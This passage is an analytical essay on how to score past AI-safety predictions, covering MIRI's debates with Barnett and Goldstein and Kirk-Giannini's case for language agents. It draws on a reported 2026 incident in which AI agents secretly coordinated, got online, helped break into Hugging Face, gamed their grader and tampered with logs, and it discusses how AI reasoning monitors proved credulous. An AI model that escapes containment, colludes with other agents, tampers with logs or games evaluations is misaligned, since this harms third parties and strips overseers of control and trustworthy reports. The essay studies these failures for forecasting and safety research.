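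The defender then distinguished two ways of scoring predictions. A scorer can deduct points from everyone who failed to make the correct prediction, including those who said nothing, or only from people who made an incorrect one. Either rule works if the scorer applies it to everyone. Neither rule gives credit for a prediction that was kept secret, and no rule should, because otherwise anyone could claim to have known all along. The defender eventually agreed that the posts were evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement of which research would succeed, though not necessarily against his judgement of which would be safe.

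Other people's memories of what an author said are as unreliable as the author's own. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter claimed that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group that symbolic (logic-based) AI would lead to AGI and deep learning would not. He dated the exchange to 2015 or 2016 in one comment and to about 2017 in another. Another reader called the claim made up and quoted the 2008 line about a computer the size of the moon. The commenter insisted that he was right, then found the old Facebook comments. On 18 January 2026 he added a notice to what he had written, saying that he had misremembered some important details and that readers should treat his recollections as unreliable.

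He deserves credit for taking such trouble over an old argument, which few people do. The correction removes one piece of evidence that Yudkowsky had preferred symbolic AI, but it doesn't show that he had believed in deep learning in those years. The line from 2008 hadn't refuted the original claim either, because people can change their minds in eight years and the two sides may have meant different things by their terms. A bystander pointed out that people use "good old-fashioned AI" to mean deduction with hand-typed symbols, but also to mean everything that isn't deep learning, which includes many other methods. Only the old comments, which had been available throughout, could settle what Yudkowsky had said.

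### Barnett and MIRI on specifying human values

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that researchers at MIRI should become more optimistic about alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what people want. His evidence was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. He was mainly addressing Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

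Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. In a good example from an early essay by Yudkowsky, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you wish for her to be far from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building.

- An AI *understands* your values if it knows that you wanted her alive and unhurt. It may still lie about this or say nothing.
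- People have *specified* your values if they have an explicit function that they can consult about any outcome, and that ranks outcomes much as you would. It would put a safe rescue above a rescue with bad burns, and both above a fatal fall.
- An AI *cares* about your values if it acts to bring about the outcomes that such a function ranks highly.

Barnett thought that MIRI's researchers had called it hard to specify human values, and that GPT-4 comes close to doing it, because people can ask the model which outcomes are good and get answers about as sensible as an average person's. He agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

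Barnett quoted many texts in support. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and answered with a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong objective. Soares wrote in the same year that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In 2017 Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. He thought the critical work was mostly designing a good process for learning what people value and connecting the AI's choices correctly to the result. Barnett also cited a page on the reference website Arbital, which he assumed was by Yudkowsky. Its author wanted a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and calculates the universe's true value to us. The author thought such a function would probably solve "the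 whole problem", but as of 2017 no proposed formal method of getting one had survived criticism.

Yudkowsky replied that he had worried about getting complicated human values into an AI's goals, not into its beliefs. Soares had already said he remembered people arguing that an AI could of course learn about human values from Wikipedia, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger saw that such statements would not persuade anyone who suspected MIRI of rewriting its past, so he went through Barnett's quotations one by one and restored the surrounding passages, as the second and third steps of the procedure require.

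Some of these claims look different in context. The AI in Yudkowsky's fable has the goal of producing smiles. At first it makes people happy, but once it is clever enough, it offers to inject them with heroin. It discusses this with the programmers in English, and later hides its plans when it realises that they would disapprove. Bensinger took the moral to be that a goal can work well while an AI is weak and fail badly when the AI becomes powerful. Soares's sentence about extracting preferences comes from a discussion of the technical job of finding the part of an AI that represents somebody's preferences and connecting it to the AI's goals, in a way that still works after the AI changes its whole picture of the world. Asking a chatbot for its opinion does not do that. Bensinger also wondered what the new function was for, since people could always have asked a human which outcomes are good.

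But he conceded that MIRI's term "value specification" had probably been needlessly confusing. Its researchers had chosen the term in 2014 for the part of alignment that remains once somebody can make an AI reliably maximise something simple, such as the amount of diamond in the world. They considered this "a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". He also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

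These texts refute the popular story that MIRI expected AI not to understand what people want, which Barnett also rejected. They also count against the opposite story, that MIRI had only ever thought it would be hard to make an AI care about what people want. Soares named two difficulties in 2017, and "smallish but nontrivial" means more than zero. A milder version of MIRI's account, that choosing the goal was the smaller difficulty, fits most of the record but does not fit the Arbital page well.

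One of Barnett's quotations supports his argument less than it seems to. MIRI's technical agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form. The same passage then suggested that an AI could learn values from examples, as programs learn to recognise cats. GPT-4 learned from examples, so its success does not contradict the passage and may even support it. Barnett more or less accepted this when he concluded that the complexity of human values is mainly a reason to have AI learn them instead of programming them by hand.

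The largest undecided question is how good the function would have to be. The Arbital page describes one that captures our values "in all its glory", while Barnett asks only for the judgement of an ordinary person. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had said elsewhere that he wasn't demanding perfection and would settle for an AI that does not kill literally everyone. Another commenter replied that even this needs a very robust function, because a powerful AI that searches for whatever gets the most approving answers may find outcomes that sound good to people but are terrible. A function could agree with ordinary people about burning buildings and still fail under that kind of search. None of the old passages quoted by either side states a required accuracy or a test, so GPT-4 can't show who was right about this. Barnett did offer to bet on a narrower question, whether AI would soon distinguish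 good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. That bet could be scored, but his opponents could lose it without giving up anything they had said about caring.

A year later, Barnett stood by his post but regretted its careless wording. He restated his main idea as the claim that many people on the forum LessWrong around 2015 had expected a general AI to follow its instructions rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually do what the user means. This is a different claim, about a whole community and about how AI behaves, and checking it would require reading a fair sample of the forum's posts from those years. Critics can reinterpret their own claims as easily as the people they criticise can, but Barnett avoided this problem by saying openly that the new version was not identical to what he had written before.

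Yudkowsky had added a disclaimer to the essay about the burning building. A reviewer of Barnett's post called the disclaimer an implausible denial that the essay was a parable about AI. Another reviewer argued that people who read the old essays today know what is in them better than people who read them in 2008, and that this applies to Yudkowsky himself. That is probably true of the wording, but today's readers also know about GPT-4 and may not know which arguments the author was answering. A scorer should work from a copy of the essay that predates the disclaimer, and record the disclaimer separately as a later statement.

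### The defence that it was never a prediction

When an old scenario fails to come true, its author may say that it was never a forecast. The author may say they conceded favourable assumptions to the other side to argue that a problem is hard even then.

A MIRI employee wrote in 2025 that people used to assure MIRI that any competent laboratory would keep an advanced AI off outside networks and let only a few trusted, monitored employees interact with it. MIRI answered that a sufficiently capable AI would escape anyway. Laboratories then connected their systems to the internet and let anyone talk to them, and some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong. He thought these people were confused, and he was right if his account of the exchange is accurate.

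To see when such a defence works, imagine that a security consultant tells a bank, "Thieves could rob this vault even if all your guards were honest," and the guards turn out to be crooks. The consultant never predicted that the guards would be honest, and the warning is now more urgent. But suppose the consultant's reason was that honest guards are trusting and will open the door to anyone in a police uniform. Crooked guards may be far more suspicious of the police. The vault may still be in danger, but the consultant needs a new argument to show it.

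The defence therefore holds if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Did the author present the assumption as a concession at the time, for instance with the words "even if", or by taking it from an opponent?
- Is the real situation at least as difficult as the imagined one in every respect that the argument relies on?
- Would the author have refused credit for foresight if the scenario had come true?

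The example of the isolated AI does well on this test. The assumption came from MIRI's opponents, who had promised isolation, so MIRI could hardly have claimed credit for predicting it. A system that already has internet access also has less to escape from. The scorer should still look up the original exchange, because the employee was describing it from memory.

The enchanted broom is harder to read as an "even if" argument. Soares said of it, "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic." Comparing it only with other fiction softens the claim, but people do not usually call a scenario realistic when they mean it as a concession. Bensinger maintained that the broom illustrated how hard it is to define even a small task so that carrying it out to the letter does no damage. That is a serious point about goals, and may well be what Soares meant, but it does not make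 his remark an "even if". Bensinger was franker about an essay of his own, in which a programmer writes an AI's goals by hand. He said that if he had meant the plan would fail even if someone could write those goals, he "should have made that 'even if' louder".

The broom is also a poor guide to how difficult AI is to deal with. Language models are harder than the broom in one way, because nobody wrote their goals or can simply read them. They may be easier in another, because they learned from human writing and usually do what people mean. MIRI's supporters dispute that this helps much with a far more powerful system. They may be right, but they have to argue for it from how such systems work, not from the broom.

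The employee applied the same defence to Yudkowsky's opinions about neural networks. He said the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been essential to MIRI's case, because Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be hard even for a machine that its builders thoroughly understood. The employee added that deep learning had made matters worse by producing machines that their builders don't understand. The chapter Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 supports part of this, because it describes opaque techniques as the bad case. So the arrival of neural networks does not by itself refute his argument that alignment is hard. But the defence does not cover "I'm no fan of neurons", which was an opinion about a technology, not an assumption made for the sake of argument. The employee didn't claim that it did, and granted that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about AI methods had turned out wrong.

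He thought these errors mattered little, and compared them to failing to predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. An observer can still be confident that Stockfish will win. That confidence is justified in chess because strong programs have beaten people repeatedly. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI more intelligent than humanity, so confidence about the result has to come from an argument about how such an AI would work. Wrong guesses about which methods succeed are some evidence that the person making the argument doesn't understand the subject well, though much weaker evidence than a mistake in the argument itself.

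Even if the isolated AI was only an assumption, MIRI still claimed that a capable AI would escape from isolation, and the scorer should grade that claim when there is evidence about it. The scorer also has to hold the author to the published conclusion. One critic complained that the employee was defending the statement that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe, while MIRI's position was that building it would almost certainly kill everyone. The employee denied that the two claims conflicted. They need separate resolution criteria anyway, because an AI could be very hard to make safe and still not kill everyone.

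## Putting a claim into a form that can be scored: the case of language agents

Once a scorer has established what an author wrote, the next task is to turn it into a statement that can prove true or false. For an architecture claim, this means filling in eight fields. Suppose someone says only "Rule-based warehouse robots are safer." Each missing field causes its own kind of trouble:

- *Favoured architecture.* Some robots combine hand-written rules with a neural network that interprets the camera images. If the author never said whether these count as rule-based, supporters can claim them when they behave well and disown them when they don't.
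- *Comparator.* The robots may injure fewer people than neural robots do, but more than workers with trolleys. The claim is then true or false depending on which of these the scorer happens to pick.
- *Safety property.* Rule-based robots may have fewer accidents but be harder to stop once an accident begins. The author can point to whichever fact sounds better.
- *Capability level.* A robot that barely moves will barely hurt anyone. If the two kinds of robot don't shift the same number of parcels, the one with fewer accidents may simply be doing less.
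- *Conditions.* The author may have assumed that trained engineers would maintain the rules. If the text does not mention this, the scorer may blame the claim for accidents in neglected warehouses, or the author may think of the condition only after an accident.
- *Date.* Without a deadline the claim can never fail, because next year's robots might still vindicate it.
- *Probability.* An author who was 55 per cent sure receives the same credit, or the same blame, as one who was 99 per cent sure.
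- *What would count against it.* The author may put one accident down to a bad sensor, the next to a careless worker and the one after that to a wet floor. Each explanation may be true, but an author who never named a result that would refute the claim can go on like this forever.

### What Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claimed

The journal *AI & Society* published Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for language agents on 19 August 2023. Their claim is good to practise on because they name their rivals and give numbers. They think language agents avoid or reduce three problems with training AI.

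One problem is reward misspecification, where the reward doesn't match the intended goal. It led one agent to flip a Lego brick instead of stacking it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that with a language agent, you can just write "Try to win the race."

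Another problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a goal that merely coincides with it during training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with few chests and many keys, it pursued keys for their own sake as well as opening chests. A language agent would have learned that a key is only useful for opening a chest.

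The remaining problem is that neural networks are opaque. The authors argue that this matters less when an agent keeps its goals and plans as sentences. They compare this with the way we explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, without examining their neurons.

Their paper fills in the fields as follows:

| Field | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Favoured architecture | A program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores beliefs, goals and plans as sentences, as in Smallville |
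| Comparator | "Traditional" reinforcement-learning and supervised-learning agents |
| Safety property | A lower probability that people lose control of an AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe |
| Capability level | AGI, meaning an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals |
| Conditions | Somebody develops AGI. The argument also relies on facts about how language agents work, but does not list them as conditions |
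| Date | None; 2070 appears only as an example of a date by which AGI might exist |
| Probability | A fall from about 0.1 to either 0.019 or 0.0005 |
| What would count against it | Nothing named |

The choice of comparator is less settled than it appears in the table. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini later compared adopting a safety strategy with a baseline in which AI research continues at its normal rate without one. This baseline can give a different answer, because if companies would have built language agents anyway for their usefulness, promoting them changes nothing, even if they are much safer than their rivals.

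### How ten per cent became one in two thousand

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who divided the path to catastrophe into propositions and gave each a probability. They use four of these propositions. Each probability assumes that somebody has developed AGI and that the propositions above it in the table are true. They thought that language agents make the first and third propositions "very substantially" less likely and the second "moderately" less likely, and they calculated the result for two meanings of those words.

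| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large cuts | Modest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI with an acceptably low chance of seeking power is much harder to build than similar AGI without that safeguard | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems will meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This will grow until humanity permanently loses power | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
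| All four together | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.019 |

Carlsmith's total is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10 per cent. In the column of large cuts, "very substantially" means dividing by ten and "moderately" means halving, so the risk falls by a factor of 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. In the column of modest cuts, "very substantially" means halving and "moderately" means cutting by a quarter, so the risk falls by a factor of about 5.

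The authors summarise the change as "approximately one order of magnitude", a tenfold cut to about 0.01, which lies between their two results but much nearer the modest one. They admit that they find it hard to assign precise probabilities and offer the calculations as illustrations, so it would be unfair to hold them to 0.0005. But a reader who knew only the words "very substantially" could misjudge the claimed reduction by a factor of nearly 40.

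The figures also combine the safety claim with the success claim, because the authors considered both how safe language agents are and how likely people are to use them. Even if language agents carried no risk and every other kind of AGI still carried Carlsmith's 10 per cent, a total of 0.0005 would require a 99.5 per cent chance that AGI takes the form of language agents. A total of 0.019 would require a chance of about 81 per cent. These required chances would be lower if safe language agents helped people to control the dangerous kinds, but the authors do not make that argument. Their figures therefore depend heavily on a forecast about what companies will build.

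Waiting for the outcome will not settle much. If humanity loses control of AGI, probably nobody will be calculating Brier scores. If AGI arrives and there is no catastrophe, that result had a probability of 0.9995 on the bolder figure and 0.90 on Carlsmith's, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A scorer has to examine the reasons behind the numbers, and these come down to five claims:

- An agent that receives its goal in plain language does not suffer from reward misspecification.
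- People can read the agent's plans, and so can detect and disable a dangerous agent.
- The language model does not know that its outputs drive an agent.
- The model's weights do not change while the agent is in use.
- Language agents will displace reinforcement-learning agents.

The paper calls the wide use of language agents likely. It does not explicitly claim that they will largely replace the alternatives, but the low totals make sense only if they do.

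### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to find and exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, and it intended them to work separately and without internet access. The agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, and many of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not direct or oversee the break-in and did not know about it for several days.

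Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on a shared message board. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others.

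The agents were trying to cheat on the test and had not set out to attack anyone. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they had a cheat for all of ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to Shivam, many of them had concluded that their tasks were impossible.

Interpretations of the incident changed as more evidence came out. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the system's designers did not intend) but no sign of scheming or attempts to mislead users. By late August, investigators had found the attempts to tamper with logs. OpenAI at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned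 models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anyone who had scored a claim about language agents in July would have had to rescore it in September.

The August account may not be final either. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week, although the agents had misbehaved for about two months. The investigators did state that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

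People also disagree about who or what is to blame. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that OpenAI had explicitly prompted the model to pursue advanced exploitation, that is, to behave like a hacker. Media researcher Johannes Klingebiel told the outlet that talk of an AI "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model. Stamos and Woodward suggested that the agents had followed their instructions too zealously. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* rejects this and argues that the agents were probably gaming the grader.

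The disagreement affects the score. If OpenAI simply gave reckless orders, the incident is mostly evidence about OpenAI. If the agents took a sensible order too far, they lacked the common sense that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected of them. If they were gaming the grader, training had given them an aim that competed with the one in their instructions. The attempts to fool the scorer fit the last explanation best, because the order to find weaknesses in software didn't call for faking the result. But the explanations are compatible, and OpenAI's prompt and weak containment probably made the consequences worse.

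### Scoring the five parts

#### Plain-language goals and reward misspecification

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote that telling an agent what to do in natural language "effectively eliminates" worries about reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. They were right that a good language model can distinguish winning a race from circling in a lagoon. But an agent can understand its instructions and still do something else. Barnett and MIRI disagreed over this same gap between understanding and caring.

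Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains how the gap can arise. Early language models learned to predict text and could not carry out complex tasks. Companies wanted agents, so they added training on tasks such as coding, hacking and playing games. This training favours whatever leads to success, so it can give the model success-based aims that are not in its instructions. Although the instructions are in plain language, the reward that shaped the model is still a formula or grading program, which designers can get wrong, as they did in CoastRunners.

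Experiments support this. According to *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, large-scale reinforcement learning made some OpenAI models that had not yet had safety training more inclined to do what the grader favoured, even where a user or developer wanted something else. The essay adds that this doesn't prove the same tendency caused the incident. In another experiment, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat and also behaved worse in other ways. When the researchers penalised cheating in a second run on the same tasks, the model's misbehaviour scores did not rise.

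July's episode is not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by faking results and escaping test environments. METR wants investigators to find out whether reinforcement learning caused such behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations".

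This refutes the claim that plain-language goals eliminate the problem, but it does not show that they are useless. Forty-four is a count, not a rate, so nobody can tell from it whether today's agents cheat more or less often than the boat in CoastRunners would at equally difficult work. The July test was also unusually harsh. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among its explanations, and an agent that can honestly report failure may have less reason to cheat.

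#### Readable plans

A reader of the paper pointed out in 2023 that stored English may not mean what it seems to. A program could store the task "Write a poem" as "Do not write a poem" and reverse the change before acting. One of the authors answered that the sentences can depart from their ordinary meanings, as long as anyone who knows the program can work out how to translate them.

By that standard the agents in the incident were readable. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes more than a thousand transcripts of their reasoning, along with messages full of capital letters and exclamation marks. When the agents obtained login details for Hugging Face, one of them announced a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" Another agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious in a passage of its reasoning quoted in *Brief independent investigation of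 agents’ behavior*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Investigators could hardly have explained what hundreds of agents were doing, or found the one that refused, if the agents had exchanged only numbers.

But the paper's argument needs more than legible text. The paper lowers the probability of the third proposition, that power-seeking will grow until humanity loses power, because a dangerous language agent would be "much easier to detect and disable". In July the agents wrote down what they were doing, but nobody detected them in time. OpenAI admitted that early signs of misbehaviour could have triggered an earlier response, ITPro reports.

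Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had also suggested that a weaker AI could check each plan and block the dangerous ones. The investigators later did something similar when they used AI models to analyse the agents' reasoning. Wijk told The Indian Express that these models were often swayed by what they read, and that the main problem was that their analysis was "very credulous". This suggests that a checker can misjudge an agent's reasoning even when it can read all of it. It isn't a direct test of the proposal, though, because checking a plan in advance is simpler than reconstructing a conspiracy from thousands of messages.

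The fairest score is that the agents' plans were readable but the predicted benefit did not follow. A defender of the claim can reply that the safeguard was good and OpenAI failed to use it. OpenAI now intends to use more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. A single incident cannot show whether written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to behaviour. That would require measuring monitorability across many models.

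#### A model that does not know it drives an agent

One worry about language agents is that the language model inside might have its own goals and secretly steer the agent towards them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this would be very difficult, because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent and it has no information about how the agent works.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Kirk-Giannini explained the point to a commenter. In their example, a model like GPT-4 answers varied prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and retains none of them. Occasionally, somebody asks it to rate the importance of some sentences. To exploit the agent behind that request, the model would have to infer that the agent exists, make a plan for manipulating it, and store the plan somewhere it could retrieve it without people finding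 it.

This described Smallville well, but it does not describe the agents of 2026, whose developers train them to use tools and finish long tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that found other agents' notes often realised they could collaborate, and went on to assign each other work. They evidently had plenty of information about what they were and how their surroundings worked.

The agents also got round the problem of storing a plan by using the message board. The paper had argued that a plan in the agent's memory "would not be secret". Anyone who found the message board could read it too, but for a while no employee was looking. The claim that the model doesn't know its role is therefore false for these agents, and they lack the safety that was meant to follow from it. None of this shows that the underlying models had long-term goals of their own, since cheating in a test is a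 much more modest aim.

#### Weights that do not change in use

When a company runs a finished model, the weights normally stay the same, so the literal claim holds for most agents in everyday use. The paper's argument relied on this claim because a model that cannot learn from running an agent cannot gradually learn to manipulate the agent.

The commenter on the forum had already found the gap in this argument. Developers do change the weights during training, based on how the model behaves on fairly long tasks. "Loosely speaking", the commenter wrote, this tells the model that it will serve as the foundation for an agent. Modern reinforcement learning makes the objection stronger, because developers run the model as an agent, grade the result and adjust the weights many times before anybody uses the finished agent.

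The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects that this matters for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's timeline begins with a training run in May. He thinks the key to what went wrong may be that the behaviour arose while OpenAI was training a new model. Shivam likewise reports that agents were leaving notes for one another during training runs in May, but describes the events of July as part of an evaluation. It is unclear how much the agents' weights changed between the early notes and the attack. The claim still holds for finished models, but it offers much less protection than the authors thought.

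#### The displacement of reinforcement learning

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave four reasons to expect that people would use language agents widely. The agents would be more capable and easier to use than their rivals, customers and governments would prefer systems that can explain themselves, and the safety benefits would attract investment. Language agents did spread, and four of the largest AI companies gave METR access to internal agents for the risk report that documented the 44 cases.

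Reinforcement learning spread along with language agents. The authors had written that language agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and that investment would then flow to reinforcement learning. They suggested adding modules that use reinforcement learning for narrow jobs, such as learning to work a particular tool. Companies instead used it on the language model itself, the part that makes the plans. The authors therefore deserve credit for predicting that people would use language agents and for noticing what might push companies towards reinforcement learning, but not for predicting that language agents would displace reinforcement learning.

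### When the favoured architecture and its rival merge

The claim contrasts language agents with reinforcement-learning agents, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident were both. They received goals in words, reasoned in words and used tools, as language agents do. Their developers had also trained their underlying models with rewards, as in reinforcement learning.

The two were never entirely separate. GPT-4, which the paper uses as an example of the model inside a language agent, had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model receives rewards for answers that people like. The paper warns that such training is prone to reward misspecification. But rewarding a model for pleasing answers is very different from rewarding it for completing hours of work by whatever means succeed, so the later merger was still a large change.

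Today's agents have plain-language goals but are also trained with reinforcement learning, which makes the evidence easy to abuse. When an agent behaves well, a supporter of language agents can credit its plain-language goals, and when it cheats, the supporter can blame reinforcement learning. A critic can do the reverse. Suppose "likely" in the original forecast meant a probability of 0.8 that people would widely use language agents. The forecast's Brier score is then 0.04, which is very good, if today's agents count as language agents, and 0.64, which is very bad, if they don't.

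Two narrower questions are more useful than the old contest. The first is whether keeping an agent's goals and plans in sentences makes it safer if the training stays the same, and the second is whether training by reward makes it more dangerous if the surrounding program stays the same. We can't answer either question from the Hugging Face incident, because every agent in it had both features. The experiment with the penalty for cheating is more informative about training, since the tasks were the same in both runs. But both runs used reinforcement learning, so it shows that a bad reward does harm, not that all training by reward does.

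Some readers' predictions were recorded before the merger, so we can judge whether it was foreseeable without the hindsight bias of relying on the fact that it happened. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expected developers to train special versions of language models to act as agents, and thought these would probably be more useful or profitable than the kind the authors had in mind. Another reader predicted that developers would improve language agents with reinforcement learning, and thought this would make the agents capable of surprising and dangerous moves and push them towards reasoning that people cannot read.

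One of the three investigators, who had unusually good reasons to be thinking about such things, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident had surprised her. It would be unreasonable to mark the authors down for failing to foresee hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board, but it is reasonable to mark them down for giving too little weight to a merger that their own readers described to them.

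### A strict verdict and a generous one

On a strict reading, which follows the definition in the paper's abstract, a language agent is any system in which a program repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal given in words. This includes the agents of 2026. On a generous reading, the term covers only systems like those in Smallville, whose model was not trained by reward to act as an agent.

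| Claim | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language goals end reward misspecification | False | Untested in highly capable agents |
| People can read plans and so stop dangerous agents | Plans readable; agents not stopped in time | Untested in highly capable agents |
| The model does not know it drives an agent | False | True of Smallville |
| Weights do not change in use | True of finished models, but little protection | True |
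| Language agents displace reinforcement learning | They spread, but without displacing it | False |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best defence is that they chose the generous reading before they knew the outcome. When the commenter described a language model that developers had trained to behave as an agent, Kirk-Giannini replied that this was "quite different from a language agent" and pointed to Smallville. He conceded that some language agents might be no safer than ordinary reinforcement learning, but wrote that he and Goldstein were claiming that "there are ways of setting up a language agent that are safer".

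The exclusion has been on record since 2023, so it was not invented to excuse a later failure. A scorer can check whether it covers a system by asking how the developers trained it, without knowing how it behaved. The paper also recommended that companies invest in language agents instead of reinforcement learning. Companies combined the two, so it is somewhat unfair to judge the advice by the result. On this reading, the safety claim is void for the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and the paper should receive neither credit nor blame for what those agents did.

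But if the claim is only that *some* ways of building a language agent are safer, no number of badly behaved agents can refute it. The low totals of 0.019 and 0.0005 also assumed that people would use a safe design. If today's leading agents are not language agents in the paper's sense, the forecast that people would use language agents widely has so far done badly. If they are, that forecast did well, but several of the reasons for thinking language agents safe have failed. Whichever reading the authors choose, they have to apply it to both the forecast and the safety argument.

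Neither reading shows how likely an existential catastrophe is. Carlsmith's figure might have been far too high or too low, and language agents might still be safer than the agents that companies would have built if language models had never worked. On the strict reading, most of the published case for a large reduction in risk has failed. A reader who accepted a tenfold reduction in 2023 because of these arguments should now accept a smaller one, unless they have other reasons.

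The idea should be tested better, and someone who still believes it could write: "There is a 0.8 probability that, in tests run before the end of 2028, agents whose language model was not trained by reward on agent tasks will tamper with their tests less often than agents whose model was. Both kinds must run in the same program and complete the same share of the same tasks. A tie counts as false. If nobody tests such a pair, the claim is void."

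This claim fills all eight fields, though tampering with a test is much less serious than taking over the world. The requirement that both kinds of agent complete the same share of the tasks is hard to meet. Companies adopted reinforcement learning because it makes agents more capable, so an equally capable agent without it may never exist.

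## Comparing an architecture that was built with one that was not

Most claims about which architecture is safer have the same problem as the test proposed at the end of the last section. Finding out whether architecture A is safer than architecture B requires observing both do the same work equally well. Usually one has received nearly all the funding, while the other exists only as a few small programs or a proposal.

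### How little the surviving architecture can tell us

Suppose every warehouse uses neural robots, and nobody has built a rule-based robot that can do the job. Last year the neural robots injured three people per million hours. A researcher who always thought rule-based robots would be safer says these injuries prove her right.

If rule-based robots would have been safer, the probability of a year like this might be 90 per cent. If not, it might still be 85 per cent, since neural robots would have hurt people either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. An observer who gave her claim a 50 per cent chance should now give it about 51 per cent.

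Watching the neural robots for longer hardly helps. Twenty independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise the probability to 76 per cent, but twenty years of injury figures are not independent in this way, because once we know how many people neural robots injure, we learn nothing new about robots that don't exist by counting again.

The figures matter more if neural robots turn out much better or worse than people expected. Suppose the observer thinks that rule-based robots would injure between zero and six people per million hours, with every rate in that range equally likely. If neural robots injure three, there is a 50 per cent chance that rule-based robots would be safer. If neural robots injure five, the chance is 83 per cent. But the range is a guess about robots that nobody has built, and if it were zero to twelve, the chance in the second case would be only 42 per cent.

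### The case for transparent methods

The best-known claim of this kind is that logic-based programs and Bayesian networks are more transparent than neural networks, and therefore safer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worded it carefully. In their example of the bank's mortgage software, they contrast a "complicated neural network" with software based on Bayesian networks or decision trees, which they call "much more transparent to programmer inspection". (A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict.)

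"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" describes only the neural network as complicated, so it may be comparing a large network with a small decision tree. Its claim is about mortgage software, which does one job, and is easy to test because a bank can build both kinds. The paper discusses AGI separately, and says that checking an AGI's safety will mean verifying what it is trying to do.

Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 summary for MIRI also covers AGI. He presented it as "one common view", not a consensus. In this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, but people who can also read its workings have more ways to check it. A reader of MIRI's post gave the example of quicksort, a common program for sorting lists. It will be fast when tested on a thousand long random lists, but someone who reads the code can design a rare list that makes it extremely slow and use that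 list to attack the system.

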